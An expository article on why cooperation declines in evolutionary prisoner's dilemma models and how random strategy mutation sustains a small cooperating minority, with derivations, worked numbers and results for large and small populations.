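# Spontaneous strategy mutation and the persistence of low levels of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

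## The prisoner's dilemma in a population, and why cooperation dies out without mutation

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed in the 1970s, applies such games to whole populations, in which strategies that earn more spread and strategies that earn less become rarer. In the simplest models without mutation, cooperation dies out because defectors earn more than cooperators. Mutation, named by analogy with genetics, means that individuals occasionally drop their strategy and pick one at random. It creates new cooperators while selection (the spread of better-earning strategies) removes old ones, so a small fraction of cooperators can persist for as long as mutation continues.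 The size of that fraction, and whether mutation is the right explanation for cooperation in a given setting, depend on the details of the population.

### The game and its payoffs

Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The game has four payoffs: T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating against a defector. The most common textbook values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

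| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Against a cooperator, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. If both players defect, each earns 1 and neither can do better by switching alone, even though each would earn 3 if both cooperated.

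Any four payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma. Many authors also require R to exceed the average of T and S, so that two players who meet repeatedly cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating. Cooperation declines whether or not this condition holds.

The donation game is the simplest special case, and *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) calls it the benchmark for testing evolutionary dynamics of cooperation. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector does neither. The payoffs are T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, so defecting saves exactly c whoever the other player is. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. This difference affects only how fast cooperation declines.

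### From two players to a population

Now take a very large population in which a fraction x of the individuals always cooperate and the rest always defect. Suppose it is well-mixed, meaning that any two individuals are equally likely to meet. Everyone, cooperator or defector, then meets a cooperator with probability x, and the average payoffs are

f_C = xR + (1 − x)S for cooperators,

f_D = xT + (1 − x)P for defectors.

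To say how x changes, one has to say how strategies spread. Suppose first that payoffs are offspring and that offspring inherit the parent's strategy. The number of cooperators then grows at the rate f_C per head, while the population as a whole grows at the average payoff f̄ = x f_C + (1 − x) f_D. The share of cooperators rises or falls according to the gap between these rates, so dx/dt = x(f_C − f̄). Putting in the expression for f̄ gives f_C − f̄ = (1 − x)(f_C − f_D), and therefore

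dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

This is the replicator equation for two strategies. In their survey *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) trace the general version to a 1978 paper and its name to a 1983 paper.

The same equation holds for a population in which nobody is born or dies and people copy each other's strategies. Each individual occasionally looks at a randomly chosen other and, if the other earned more in the last round, copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this rule yields the replicator equation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) reports. The share of cooperators can change only when a cooperator looks at a defector or the reverse, and such pairs turn up in proportion to x(1 − x). Sometimes a defector copies a cooperator. For example,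 a defector who has just met another defector earned 1, and may look at a cooperator who was lucky enough to earn 3. But because the chance of copying is proportional to the payoff difference, the average effect over all such pairs depends only on the difference between f_C and f_D.

### Why the cooperator fraction always falls

Everything now hangs on the sign of f_C − f_D. Collecting terms gives

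f_C − f_D = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P),

which is how *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (2015) writes it. In a prisoner's dilemma R − T is negative and so is S − P. The bracket is a weighted average of these two negative numbers, with weights x and 1 − x, so it is negative for every x from 0 to 1. That is the whole proof. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 the bracket is −2x − (1 − x), or −1 − x. In the donation game it is simply −c.

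The population does not change at x = 0 or x = 1, where the factor x(1 − x) is zero. Hauert (2004), in the online tutorial *Well-mixed populations*, gives the formula for a possible third equilibrium, where both strategies earn the same payoff: x = (S − P)/(T + S − R − P). The textbook payoffs give x = −1, which is impossible for a fraction, and no prisoner's dilemma has such an equilibrium between 0 and 1. In the snowdrift game, S is larger than P, so cooperating is the better reply to a defector, and a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors exists without mutation. A population with a steady minority of cooperators may therefore be playing a different game, so one needs to know the payoffs before attributing the minority to mutation.

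Of the two resting points, only all-defect is stable. Near x = 0 a small group of cooperators shrinks at the rate P − S, and near x = 1 a small group of defectors grows at the rate T − R. For the textbook payoffs these rates are 1 and 2, so defectors invade a population of cooperators faster than cooperators disappear from a population of defectors. In Hauert's demonstration, cooperators start at 99% of the population and still go extinct.

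### How fast, and at what cost

In the donation game one can solve the equation exactly, as Traulsen and Hauert (2009) do in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*. The solution is simplest in terms of the odds x/(1 − x), the number of cooperators per defector. Differentiating the odds and using dx/dt = −c x(1 − x) shows that they shrink at the constant rate c:

x(t)/(1 − x(t)) = e^(−ct) · x(0)/(1 − x(0)).

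If c = 1 and the population starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, the odds start at 1. Cooperators fall to 1% of the population when the odds reach 1/99, after ln 99, or about 4.6, time units. Starting from 99% cooperators, the fall to 1% takes twice as long, about 9.2 units, and half of that time is spent reaching 50%. With c = 0.1, all these times are ten times longer. The length of a time unit in days or generations depends on how quickly individuals reproduce or revise their strategies.

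The benefit b does not appear in the solution because cooperators and defectors receive benefits from others equally often. The size of b therefore has no effect on how fast cooperation disappears. For the textbook payoffs, the bracket −1 − x is a little more negative than −1, and cooperation takes about 4.1 units of time to fall from 50% to 1%.

Everyone's payoff falls as cooperation declines. The average payoff in the donation game is x(b − c), since each cooperator adds b to another player's payoff and subtracts c from their own. With b = 3 and c = 1, it falls from 1 when half the population cooperates to 0.02 when 1% does. Defectors' payoff, bx, also falls as cooperators disappear. With the textbook payoffs, the average falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 2.25 when half do and 1 when no one does. Defection still spreads because selection in these models depends on relative payoffs,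 and defectors always earn more than cooperators in the same population.

### Never quite zero, and never back from zero

The exponential e^(−ct) gets as small as one likes without becoming zero, so cooperators in this model never quite disappear. That is an artefact of the infinite population. Starting from 50% with c = 1, the cooperator fraction drops below one in a million after about 14 time units, and in a real population of a million that is less than one individual. (In finite populations chance decides when the last cooperator goes, a matter for a later section.)

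If x is exactly zero, however, it stays zero. The right-hand side of the equation contains the factor x because every new cooperator is the child or the imitator of an existing one. Traulsen and Hauert call dynamics with this property non-innovative. A population made up entirely of cooperators also stays that way, because it has no defectors to inherit from or copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a case where a strictly dominated strategy survives. It also cites a 1980 theorem by Ethan Akin. If every strategy is present at the start, however rare, the replicator equation drives all strictly dominated strategies towards zero, so a single defector is enough to bring down the cooperative population.

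### What the result rests on

Cooperation also declines under rules other than the replicator equation. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that a pure strategy strictly dominated by another pure strategy vanishes under any "payoff monotonic" rule, meaning any rule that always gives the better-earning strategy the higher growth rate. This includes some rules under which people sometimes copy someone who earns less. Under one such rule, pairwise comparison, an individual copies a randomly chosen other with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is the other's payoff minus the individual's own and β sets how strongly payoffs count. In a large population playing the donation game, the odds of cooperation then shrink exponentially at the rate tanh(βc/2), compared with c under the replicator equation. If β and c both equal 1, cooperation takes about 10 time units to fall from 50% to 1%. Mistakes about whom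 to copy slow the decline but cannot stop it, because imitators can only copy strategies that somebody still uses.

The result fails under some other rules for revising strategies. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) discusses imitation rules that favour strategies simply for being rare or frequent, under which a dominated strategy may survive even in a game with only two strategies. A bias towards rare strategies could keep cooperators at a low level without any mutation, and an observer might find the outcome hard to distinguish from the effect of mutation.

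*Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2020) studies players who revise their strategy by experiment instead of copying others. They try each action k times against random opponents and adopt the one with the higher average payoff. With one trial of each action, defection is stable from every starting point, but with two trials it is unstable for the textbook payoffs. Suppose a tiny fraction ε of the population cooperates. A player who tries cooperation twice meets one cooperator with probability of about 2ε, and then averages 1.5 from payoffs of 3 and 0. Two trials of defection against defectors average 1, so this player takes up cooperation, and cooperators become about twice as common among those who revise as in the population before. With four or more trials, meeting a single cooperator gives an average of at most 3/4, which is less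 than 1, so defection is stable again. Lucky meetings have no such effect in the replicator equation, which uses average payoffs over the whole population.

Given that strategies spread according to average payoffs, four assumptions do the work.

- *Random meetings.* Cooperators and defectors have the same chance x of meeting a cooperator. If cooperators met each other more often than that, with a probability higher by r than the defectors' chance, the bracket in the donation game would be rb − c, which is positive when r exceeds c/b.
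- *One round.* Nobody can answer a defection, because the two players do not meet again with any memory of it. In a repeated game the bracket can change sign.
- *Two fixed strategies.* Each individual always cooperates or always defects. Nobody can stay out of the game, punish a defector, or cooperate only with some partners.
- *Faithful copying.* Offspring have exactly the parent's strategy, imitators copy exactly what they see, and nobody changes strategy for any other reason.

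The following cases relax these assumptions, starting with faithful copying. Keeping the other three for now isolates the effect of random strategy changes when every cooperator they create still earns less than the defectors around it.

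## A large well-mixed population with random strategy changes

The population is still large and well mixed and still plays the donation game, but copying is now imperfect. At each update, an individual drops its strategy with probability μ, the mutation rate, and picks one of the two at random. Half of these picks are the old strategy, so a defector mutates into a cooperator with probability μ/2, and vice versa. This would be a genetic mutation in microbes or animals, and exploration in people who copy each other, meaning that they try a strategy for reasons other than payoff.

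Defectors make up a share 1 − x of the population, so new cooperators appear at the rate (μ/2)(1 − x). Cooperators turn into defectors at the rate (μ/2)x. The difference is (μ/2)(1 − 2x), and adding it to the replicator equation gives

dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x) + (μ/2)(1 − 2x).

This is the replicator-mutator equation for the donation game. The selection term, −c·x(1 − x), is negative whenever both strategies are present. The mutation term, (μ/2)(1 − 2x), is positive when cooperators are a minority. With no cooperators, the selection term is zero and mutation adds cooperators at rate μ/2, so a population of only defectors is no longer an equilibrium.

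### Where the population settles

Setting dx/dt to zero and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation,

c·x² − (c + μ)x + μ/2 = 0,

with the solutions [c + μ ± √(c² + μ²)]/(2c). The solution with the plus sign is larger than 1, because the square root alone exceeds c. That leaves one equilibrium between 0 and 1:

x* = [c + μ − √(c² + μ²)]/(2c).

The cooperator fraction x converges to x* from every starting point. The rate of change dx/dt equals μ/2 at x = 0 and −μ/2 at x = 1, and it changes sign only at x*, so x rises from any value below x* and falls from any value above it. At x = 1/2 the mutation term is zero and selection reduces x at the rate c/4, so x* is less than one half.

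Mutation thus moves the stable resting point from 0 up to x* and the unstable one from 1 to a value above 1, where it has no meaning.

| Mutation rate μ (with c = 1) | Equilibrium fraction x* | Approximation μ/(2c) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The fraction of cooperators depends only on the ratio of μ to c. It is 0.048 with c = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, the same as with c = 1 and μ = 0.1. The benefit b doesn't affect this fraction, just as it didn't affect the speed of the decline, so the fraction is the same whether b is twice c or a hundred times c.

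The population takes about as long to approach x* as cooperation takes to decline without mutation. Small deviations from x* shrink at the rate √(c² + μ²), which is barely more than c when mutation is rare. With c = 1 and μ = 0.01, a population that starts with 50% cooperators reaches 1% after about 5.3 time units, compared with 4.6 without mutation, and then levels off at 0.5%. A population that starts with no cooperators reaches 95% of that level after three time units.

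The last row of the table needs caution because, if μ is a probability per update, μ = 1 means that everybody always picks at random, and half of the population should cooperate. The equation gives 0.29 because it adds mutation on top of selection, as if a mutating individual still compared payoffs. If a mutating individual skips the comparison, the selection term is multiplied by 1 − μ. This raises x* from 0.048 to 0.052 at μ = 0.1, hardly changes it at lower rates, and gives exactly one half at μ = 1.

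### Inflow divided by disadvantage

For small μ, the square root in the formula is close to c, and x* is close to μ/(2c). When cooperators are rare, dx/dt is approximately μ/2 − cx. New cooperators arrive at rate μ/2 and existing ones disappear at rate c per cooperator, so the two flows balance when x = μ/(2c). In general, the fraction of a disfavoured type is roughly the inflow of new individuals of that type divided by their relative disadvantage.

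Each new cooperator founds a small lineage of children or imitators, which shrinks at the rate c and lasts 1/c time units on average. With μ = 0.01 and c = 0.1, new cooperators amounting to 0.5% of the population appear in each time unit, and their lineages last ten units on average. So about 5% of the population cooperates at any time, and most of these cooperators inherited or copied their strategy from an earlier mutant.

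In a general prisoner's dilemma, selection shrinks a small group of cooperators among defectors at rate P − S. With the textbook payoffs and μ = 0.1, the fraction of cooperators is 0.046, close to the 0.048 of the donation game with c = 1, because T and R matter only in the occasional meeting with a cooperator.

Random strategy changes matter more in the borderline game where P equals S, which is no longer strictly a prisoner's dilemma. A lone cooperator among defectors loses nothing, and cooperators do worse only because defectors gain more from meeting them. Their disadvantage is x(T − R), which vanishes as they become rare, so mutation and selection balance when μ/2 = (T − R)x². With T − R = 2 and μ = 0.01, x is about 0.05, ten times the level in the donation game with c = 1. A low mutation rate can therefore sustain a noticeable minority of cooperators if they lose almost nothing by cooperating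 among defectors.

The rule also applies to pairwise comparison, where cooperation declined at the rate tanh(βc/2). With mutation, the fraction of cooperators is therefore approximately μ/(2 tanh(βc/2)), or about 1.1% when β = c = 1 and μ = 0.01. The hyperbolic tangent never exceeds 1, so this fraction never drops below μ/2, however strongly payoffs affect imitation. Selection can remove a cooperator only when that individual next updates, and by then new mutants have appeared elsewhere.

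### From harmful genes to strategies

J. B. S. Haldane studied this balance in the 1920s and 1930s, long before anyone applied it to games, to explain why harmful genes persist although selection removes them. If a gene arises at rate u per generation and its carriers have a relative disadvantage s, its frequency settles near u/s. The formula for the frequency of cooperators is the same, with u = μ/2 and s = c. If a gene harms only individuals who inherit two copies, its frequency is instead about √(u/s), because a rare gene almost always occurs in individuals with only one copy, whom it does not harm. The square root arises for the same reason in the borderline game with P = S.

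In 1935 Haldane used the balance between mutation and selection to estimate a mutation rate from the frequency of haemophilia. Men with the disease had fewer children than other men. The gene is on the X chromosome, and men carry one third of all X chromosomes, so the loss of the gene in each generation is one third of the frequency of the disease among men times their shortfall in children. The disease was not dying out, so new mutations had to make up that loss. An observer could estimate the rate of random strategy changes from a stable minority of cooperators in the same way, but only after establishing that nothing else maintains the minority.

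The equation also came from genetics. Karl Hadeler analysed a selection model with mutation in a 1981 paper on stable polymorphisms, the lasting coexistence of several gene variants. Hofbauer (1985), in *The Selection Mutation Equation*, studied how such a system changes over time when it has many variants. If the rate of each mutation depends only on the variant it produces, some quantity always increases as the system changes, so the system cannot cycle. Other mutation rates can produce stable cycles. Picking a strategy at random from all those available satisfies Hofbauer's condition. However, his result applies to fitness values like those in genetics, where two partners contribute equally to a shared outcome, and a prisoner's dilemma lacks that symmetry. With only two strategies, cycles are impossible anyway, since x can only move up or down a line.

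Bomze and Burger's *Stability by Mutation in Evolutionary Games* (1995) brought mutation into evolutionary game theory. In many games, several strategies earn the same payoff, so the population can drift along whole lines of equilibria. They showed that mutation replaces these lines with isolated stable points. Karen Page and Martin Nowak's *Unifying evolutionary dynamics* (2002) placed the replicator-mutator equation in a common framework with other equations of evolution. Researchers have since applied the equation to virus variants, social networks and the evolution of language, where a mutation means that a child learns a different grammar from the parent's.

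Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2011), in *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics*, explain that as the mutation rate μ goes to zero, the limiting states are Nash equilibria, in which no strategy in use earns less than another available one. Strictly dominated strategies, including cooperation, therefore disappear in this limit, as the formula for x* also shows.

A dominated strategy can affect the shares of the other strategies even when it is rare. Izquierdo and Izquierdo give an example with two strategies that earn the same against each other and a third that both of them beat. Mutants pick each of the three equally often, and the mutation rate is 0.0001. If the first strategy earns 0.99 against the third and the second earns 0.01, the first ends up with about 91% of the population. Exchanging these two payoffs reduces its share to about 9%. The third strategy is almost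 absent in both cases, but it determines the outcome because the other two differ only in what they earn against it. The donation game with two strategies has no such tie, so rare cooperators don't have this effect there. In games with more strategies, a few unconditional cooperators could have a large effect on the shares of the others.

### Mutation at birth and income from outside the game

So far individuals have changed strategy at a fixed rate per unit of time, whatever they earned. In most of the genetic literature mutation happens at birth, and payoffs are births. With f_C and f_D for the payoffs of cooperators and defectors and f̄ for the average, the equation then reads

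dx/dt = (1 − μ/2)·x·f_C + (μ/2)(1 − x)f_D − x·f̄.

When mutation happens at birth, individuals who earn more have more offspring and therefore produce more mutants. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*, Balabanova, Duong and Han (2025) call this kind of mutation multiplicative and call mutation at a fixed rate additive.

Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics Through Mutation*, show how the additive equation follows from the multiplicative one. They add to everyone's payoff a constant K, the background fitness, which represents births that do not depend on the game. This constant has no effect in the plain replicator equation, where only payoff differences matter, but it does when mutation happens at birth, because more births bring more mutants. They let K grow while μ shrinks, keeping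 the product μK fixed. Birth rates then become nearly equal for all types, and the mutation term becomes (μK/2)(1 − 2x). The additive equation is therefore a good description when the game affects reproduction only slightly and mutation is rare. Its μ is the mutation rate per unit of time, not per birth.

Spichtig and Egas (2019), in *When and How Does Mutation-Generated Variation Promote the Evolution of Cooperation?*, provide a check on the rule in a model with no background fitness and therefore very strong selection. They simulated an infinite population with separate generations and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each strategy has offspring in proportion to its payoff, and a fraction μ of all offspring are mutants, divided equally among the available strategies. In the one-round game, where players can only cooperate or defect, the fraction of cooperators settled at 0.0005 for μ = 0.001,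 0.0051 for μ = 0.01 and 0.0577 for μ = 0.1.

These values are close to μ/2 because a cooperator surrounded by defectors earns S = 0 and has no offspring. Its relative disadvantage, (P − S)/P, is therefore 100%, and dividing the mutant inflow of μ/2 by this disadvantage gives μ/2. Nearly every cooperator in this population is a new mutant, and Spichtig and Egas also attribute the cooperation to the inflow of mutants. At μ = 0.1 the simulated value is 15% above μ/2 because cooperators meet each other often enough to earn 0.17 on average. The population average is 1.17, so cooperators have about 15% as many offspring as the average individual.

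Spichtig and Egas also allow for income from outside the game, again a constant K that everyone receives. With the same payoffs, a rare cooperator now has K offspring for every 1 + K of a defector, so its relative disadvantage falls from 1 to 1/(1 + K). At K = 20 that is 1/21, and the rule gives (μ/2) × 21, or about 10μ. Cooperators would make up about 1% of the population at μ = 0.001. At μ = 0.01 the rule gives 10.5%, which is no longer a small fraction, and solving their equation exactly gives 8.9%. These calculations are for the one-round game. Spichtig and Egas varied K only in a three-round game, where cooperation also rose with K.

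The effect of K matters when comparing the model with a real population. If the game contributes a twentieth of an animal's reproduction, or if people decide whom to copy mostly for reasons other than these payoffs, the effective disadvantage of cooperators is small, and rare mutations sustain many more of them. Predicting the level of cooperation therefore requires knowing how strongly the payoffs affect the spread of strategies, as well as the payoffs themselves.

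### How many equilibria there are

If background income and P are both zero, mutation at birth can fail to sustain cooperation. Duong and Han (2019), in *On equilibrium properties of the replicator-mutator equation in deterministic and random games*, analyse this case for four kinds of two-player game with R = 1. A population of defectors then earns nothing, so it has no births and produces no mutants. All-defect is therefore an equilibrium at every mutation rate, though there may be others.

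In the prisoner's dilemma there can be one, two or three equilibria. With one, cooperators die out despite mutation. With two, all-defect is unstable and the population moves to a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. With three, all-defect and a mixture are both stable, and an unstable equilibrium lies between them, so cooperators survive only if enough of them are present at the start.

Apart from borderline cases, there are exactly two equilibria if and only if (μ/2)T + (1 − μ/2)S > 0. When cooperators are rare, they lose because S is negative, but the defectors they meet earn T, and a share μ/2 of the resulting offspring are cooperators. These offspring must more than make up for the cooperators' losses. In the donation game the condition becomes μ/2 > c/(b + c), and there are never three equilibria. With b = 3 and c = 1, mutation keeps cooperators in the population only if μ is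 above one half. The benefit b has no effect in the additive equation, but here it helps determine whether cooperation persists, because defectors who receive it have more offspring, some of whom are mutants.

Duong and Han drew T uniformly between 1 and 2 and S uniformly between −1 and 0. The probability of two equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma is then 3μ/(4 − 2μ) for μ up to 2/3, which is about 1.5% at μ = 0.02 and 17% at μ = 0.2. *Statistics of the number of equilibria in random social dilemma evolutionary games with mutation* (Duong and Han, 2021) completed the harder case of three equilibria, whose probability is about one in a million at μ = 0.2 and 0.16% at μ = 0.6. Two stable outcomes are therefore rare in the prisoner's dilemma. At low mutation rates, all-defect is the only equilibrium for most payoffs.

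Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *On the number of equilibria of the replicator-mutator dynamics for noisy social dilemmas*, reach a similar conclusion for payoffs that are normally distributed around known values. The probability that the prisoner's dilemma has two equilibria rises with the mutation rate and approaches zero as the mutation rate does.

These results depend on the assumption that nobody reproduces in a population of defectors. If P or the background income is positive, defectors have offspring, some of which mutate, so all-defect is no longer an equilibrium. Balabanova and colleagues prove the corresponding result for additive mutation. They study a public goods game in which each of d players may pay c into a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor r smaller than d and shared equally among all players. With any additive mutation, the game has exactly one equilibrium.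 It is stable, cooperators are a minority in it, and their share rises with both kinds of mutation. With additive mutation alone, the formula for their share is the one for x* above with c replaced by c(1 − r/d), the net cost of contributing, since contributors get back r/d of their own payment.

Duong and Han always find a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors in the snowdrift game, even as the mutation rate goes to zero, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the cooperators disappear along with mutation. This difference could show whether mutation sustains a cooperating minority in a real population. If one could halve the rate of random strategy changes, a low level of cooperation should fall by about half where mutation sustains it, and hardly change where the payoffs are those of a snowdrift game.

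### When cooperation is easier to lose than to gain

Mutation need not run equally often in both directions. Let defectors become cooperators at the rate u, and cooperators become defectors at the rate v. The equation is then

dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x) + u(1 − x) − v·x,

and the equilibrium is

x* = [c + u + v − √((c + u + v)² − 4cu)]/(2c).

Setting both rates to μ/2 gives the earlier formula. If u = 0, no new cooperators appear, and cooperators die out faster than without mutation, at rate c + v when they are rare. If v = 0, the right-hand side factors into (1 − x)(u − cx). For u < c, the population then settles at x* = u/c. For u ≥ c, mutation turns defectors into cooperators faster than selection removes cooperators, so the whole population ends up cooperating, although each cooperator still earns less than a defector would.

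When both mutation rates are well below c, the fraction of cooperators depends mainly on u, the rate at which defectors switch to cooperation, and very little on v, the rate at which cooperators switch to defection. With c = 1 and u = v = 0.005, the fraction is 0.0050. Raising v twentyfold, to 0.1, lowers it only to 0.0045, because selection already removes cooperators much faster than mutation does. By contrast, dividing u by 20 divides the fraction by about 20.

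This matters when cooperation is a complicated trait. Suppose it depends on a working gene, such as one for an enzyme that a microbe releases and its neighbours can also use. Many different changes would disable the gene and few would restore it, so u would be far smaller than v. Bauer and colleagues cite evidence that most protein-altering point mutations in fruit flies are harmful, which fits this picture, though it does not concern cooperation. With c = 0.1 and both rates at one in 100,000, cooperators would make up about one in 10,000 of the population. If regaining the gene were a thousand times rarer than losing it, they would make up about one in ten million. The equal rates in the main formula suit people choosing between two simple actions better than organisms that have to rebuild a lost function.

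The number of available strategies affects u in a similar way. If a mutant picks at random among n strategies and only one of them is to cooperate unconditionally, such cooperators enter at rate μ/n instead of μ/2, and their share falls accordingly.

### Higher payoffs without selection for cooperation

The average payoff in the donation game is x(b − c), and x* rises with μ, so mutation raises the average payoff at equilibrium. With b = 3 and c = 1, that payoff is zero without mutation, 0.01 at μ = 0.01, 0.095 at μ = 0.1 and 0.18 at μ = 0.2. If everyone cooperated, it would be 2. The donation game is a simple case of the effect named in the title of Martin Willensdorfer and Martin Nowak's 2005 paper, *Mutation in evolutionary games can increase average fitness at equilibrium*.

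Mutation can raise the average payoff here, whereas mutation to a harmful gene lowers a population's average fitness because the gene hurts its carriers and helps nobody. If cooperators lost c and nobody received b, the average payoff would also fall, by c·x*, or about μ/2. But each cooperator also gives b to someone else, so the average instead changes by about (μ/2)(b/c − 1), which is positive whenever b exceeds c. Although b does not affect the number of cooperators, a larger b increases the average payoff.

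Selection still opposes cooperation at x*. Every cooperator earns c less than every defector, so selection removes cooperators at the rate c·x*(1 − x*), and mutation replaces them at the same rate. If mutation stopped, the odds of cooperation would again shrink exponentially at the rate c. Mutation alone would make half the population cooperate. Selection keeps the fraction below half, and the stronger it is relative to mutation, the lower the fraction.

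A lineage gains no advantage by mutating more. Suppose the mutation rate were heritable and some defectors had offspring who mutated more often than others. More of their descendants would be cooperators, each earning c less than a defector, while the benefits these cooperators provided would go equally to the whole population. The lineage with the higher mutation rate would shrink, even though a population made up entirely of such lineages would earn more.

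## A small population, where chance matters

The formula for x* describes a population so large that chance averages out. With c = 1 and μ = 0.01, it gives 0.5% cooperators, which is half an individual in a population of 100 and a tenth of one in a population of 20. Since the number of cooperators must be whole, populations this small must often have none. In a small population, unlike an infinite one, cooperators can also spread by chance until everyone cooperates, even though each of them earns less than the defectors they replace.

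### One update at a time

Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2009), in *Strategy abundance in 2×2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, add mutation to the pairwise comparison rule. In a population of N individuals, j cooperate, and each individual plays against all the others and receives the average payoff. At each update, one randomly chosen individual mutates with probability μ and otherwise follows that rule, in which β sets how strongly payoffs affect the outcome. The number of cooperators therefore changes by at most one per update.

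In the donation game, a cooperator meets j − 1 other cooperators among its N − 1 opponents and earns b(j − 1)/(N − 1) − c. A defector meets all j of them and earns bj/(N − 1). The defector's advantage is

D = c + b/(N − 1),

whatever the number of cooperators. The second term appears because nobody plays against themselves, so a cooperator always has one cooperator fewer to benefit from than a defector has. The benefit b had no effect on x* in the infinite population, but in a small one it counts against cooperation. With b = 3 and c = 1, D is 1.16 for N = 20 and 1.03 for N = 100.

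The probability that the number of cooperators rises by one in an update is

T⁺(j) = (1 − μ)·(j/N)·((N − j)/N)·1/(1 + e^(βD)) + (μ/2)·(N − j)/N,

and the probability that it falls by one is

T⁻(j) = (1 − μ)·(j/N)·((N − j)/N)·1/(1 + e^(−βD)) + (μ/2)·j/N.

The first part of each expression describes copying, which requires a cooperator and a defector to be paired. The second describes mutation, which requires only an individual of the other type. With β = 0.1 and N = 20, a defector who looks at a cooperator copies it with probability 0.47, and a cooperator who looks at a defector copies it with probability 0.53, so selection only slightly biases an otherwise random process.

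### Without mutation, one strategy always takes over

If μ is zero, a population of all defectors or all cooperators stays that way, just as in the infinite case. From any mixture, the number of cooperators can rise or fall, so the population eventually reaches one of these two states. Biologists call the takeover of a whole population by one type "fixation".

Traulsen and Hauert show how to calculate the probability of fixation. Let φ_j be the probability that j cooperators eventually take over, so φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. The next change takes the population to j + 1 or j − 1, and φ_j must be the average of φ_(j+1) and φ_(j−1), weighted by the chances of these two moves. It follows that

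φ_(j+1) − φ_j = (T⁻/T⁺)·(φ_j − φ_(j−1)).

Under pairwise comparison without mutation, T⁻/T⁺ is simply e^(βD). Each additional cooperator therefore raises the chance of takeover by e^(βD) times as much as the one before. These increments form a geometric series that adds up to 1, and the first of them is the chance that a single cooperator takes over a population of defectors:

ρ_C = (e^(βD) − 1)/(e^(βDN) − 1).

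Reversing the sign of D gives the chance that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators, ρ_D = (1 − e^(−βD))/(1 − e^(−βDN)). If payoffs do not matter (β = 0), a single defector and a single cooperator each have a 1/N chance of taking over, since each individual is equally likely to be the one whose strategy everyone ends up using.

The table gives these probabilities for β = 0.1, b = 3 and c = 1. The last column is the share of time that everyone cooperates when mutation is very rare.

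| N | A single cooperator takes over | A single defector takes over | Share of time all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1% | 17% | 23% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 12% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.056% | 10% | 0.55% |
| 100 | 0.00036% | 9.8% | 0.004% |

Most single defectors also fail to take over. In a population of 100 cooperators, a lone defector is only slightly more likely to pass on its strategy than to abandon it, and its line dies out by chance nine times out of ten. Cooperators need luck at nearly every stage of their spread, so their chance of taking over falls roughly exponentially with the population size N.

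The population size at which chance takeovers stop mattering depends on the game. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, show that in general the fate of rare mutants alone cannot settle whether such takeovers matter, however large the population, because in some games a mutant does badly while rare and better once common. The donation game is simpler because cooperators are at the same disadvantage D however common they are.

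### Very rare mutation: a share of time, not a minority

Mutation lets a population leave the all-defect and all-cooperate states, where it would otherwise stay. If mutation is so rare, with μ well below 1/N², that each mutant's line dies out or takes over before the next mutant appears, the population is almost always uniform and occasionally switches between the two states.

In a population of defectors, a cooperator appears with probability μ/2 per update and takes over with probability ρ_C. Defectors appear in a population of cooperators equally often and take over with probability ρ_D. Over a long time the population must switch equally often in both directions, so the time it spends all-cooperating and all-defecting is in the ratio ρ_C to ρ_D. Dividing the two formulas gives

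ρ_C/ρ_D = e^(−βD(N − 1)) = exp[−β((N − 1)c + b)].

With β = 0.1, b = 3, c = 1 and N = 20, the exponent is −2.2 and the ratio is 0.11, so everyone cooperates about 10% of the time (0.11/1.11). With N = 100, the exponent is −10.2 and the share is about 0.004%.

The 10% is the fraction of cooperators averaged over a very long time. At almost any given moment the fraction in a single population is 0 or 100%, so a cooperating minority is hardly ever present. Among many separate populations of 20, all running for a long time, about one in ten would consist entirely of cooperators. In this model, rare mutation produces variation between groups and uniformity within them, whereas the infinite population has the same small minority of cooperators everywhere.

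The mutation rate cancels out of the ratio. Halving μ makes switches half as frequent in both directions and leaves the long-run average unchanged. The test proposed above for an infinite population, in which halving μ should halve the level of cooperation, would therefore fail here. Mutation is still necessary, since without it the population would stay in one trap forever. But the average depends on how often a disfavoured strategy reaches fixation by chance, which in turn depends on N, β and the payoffs. In the population of 20, raising b from 3 to 10 lowers the share of time spent cooperating from 10% to 5%.

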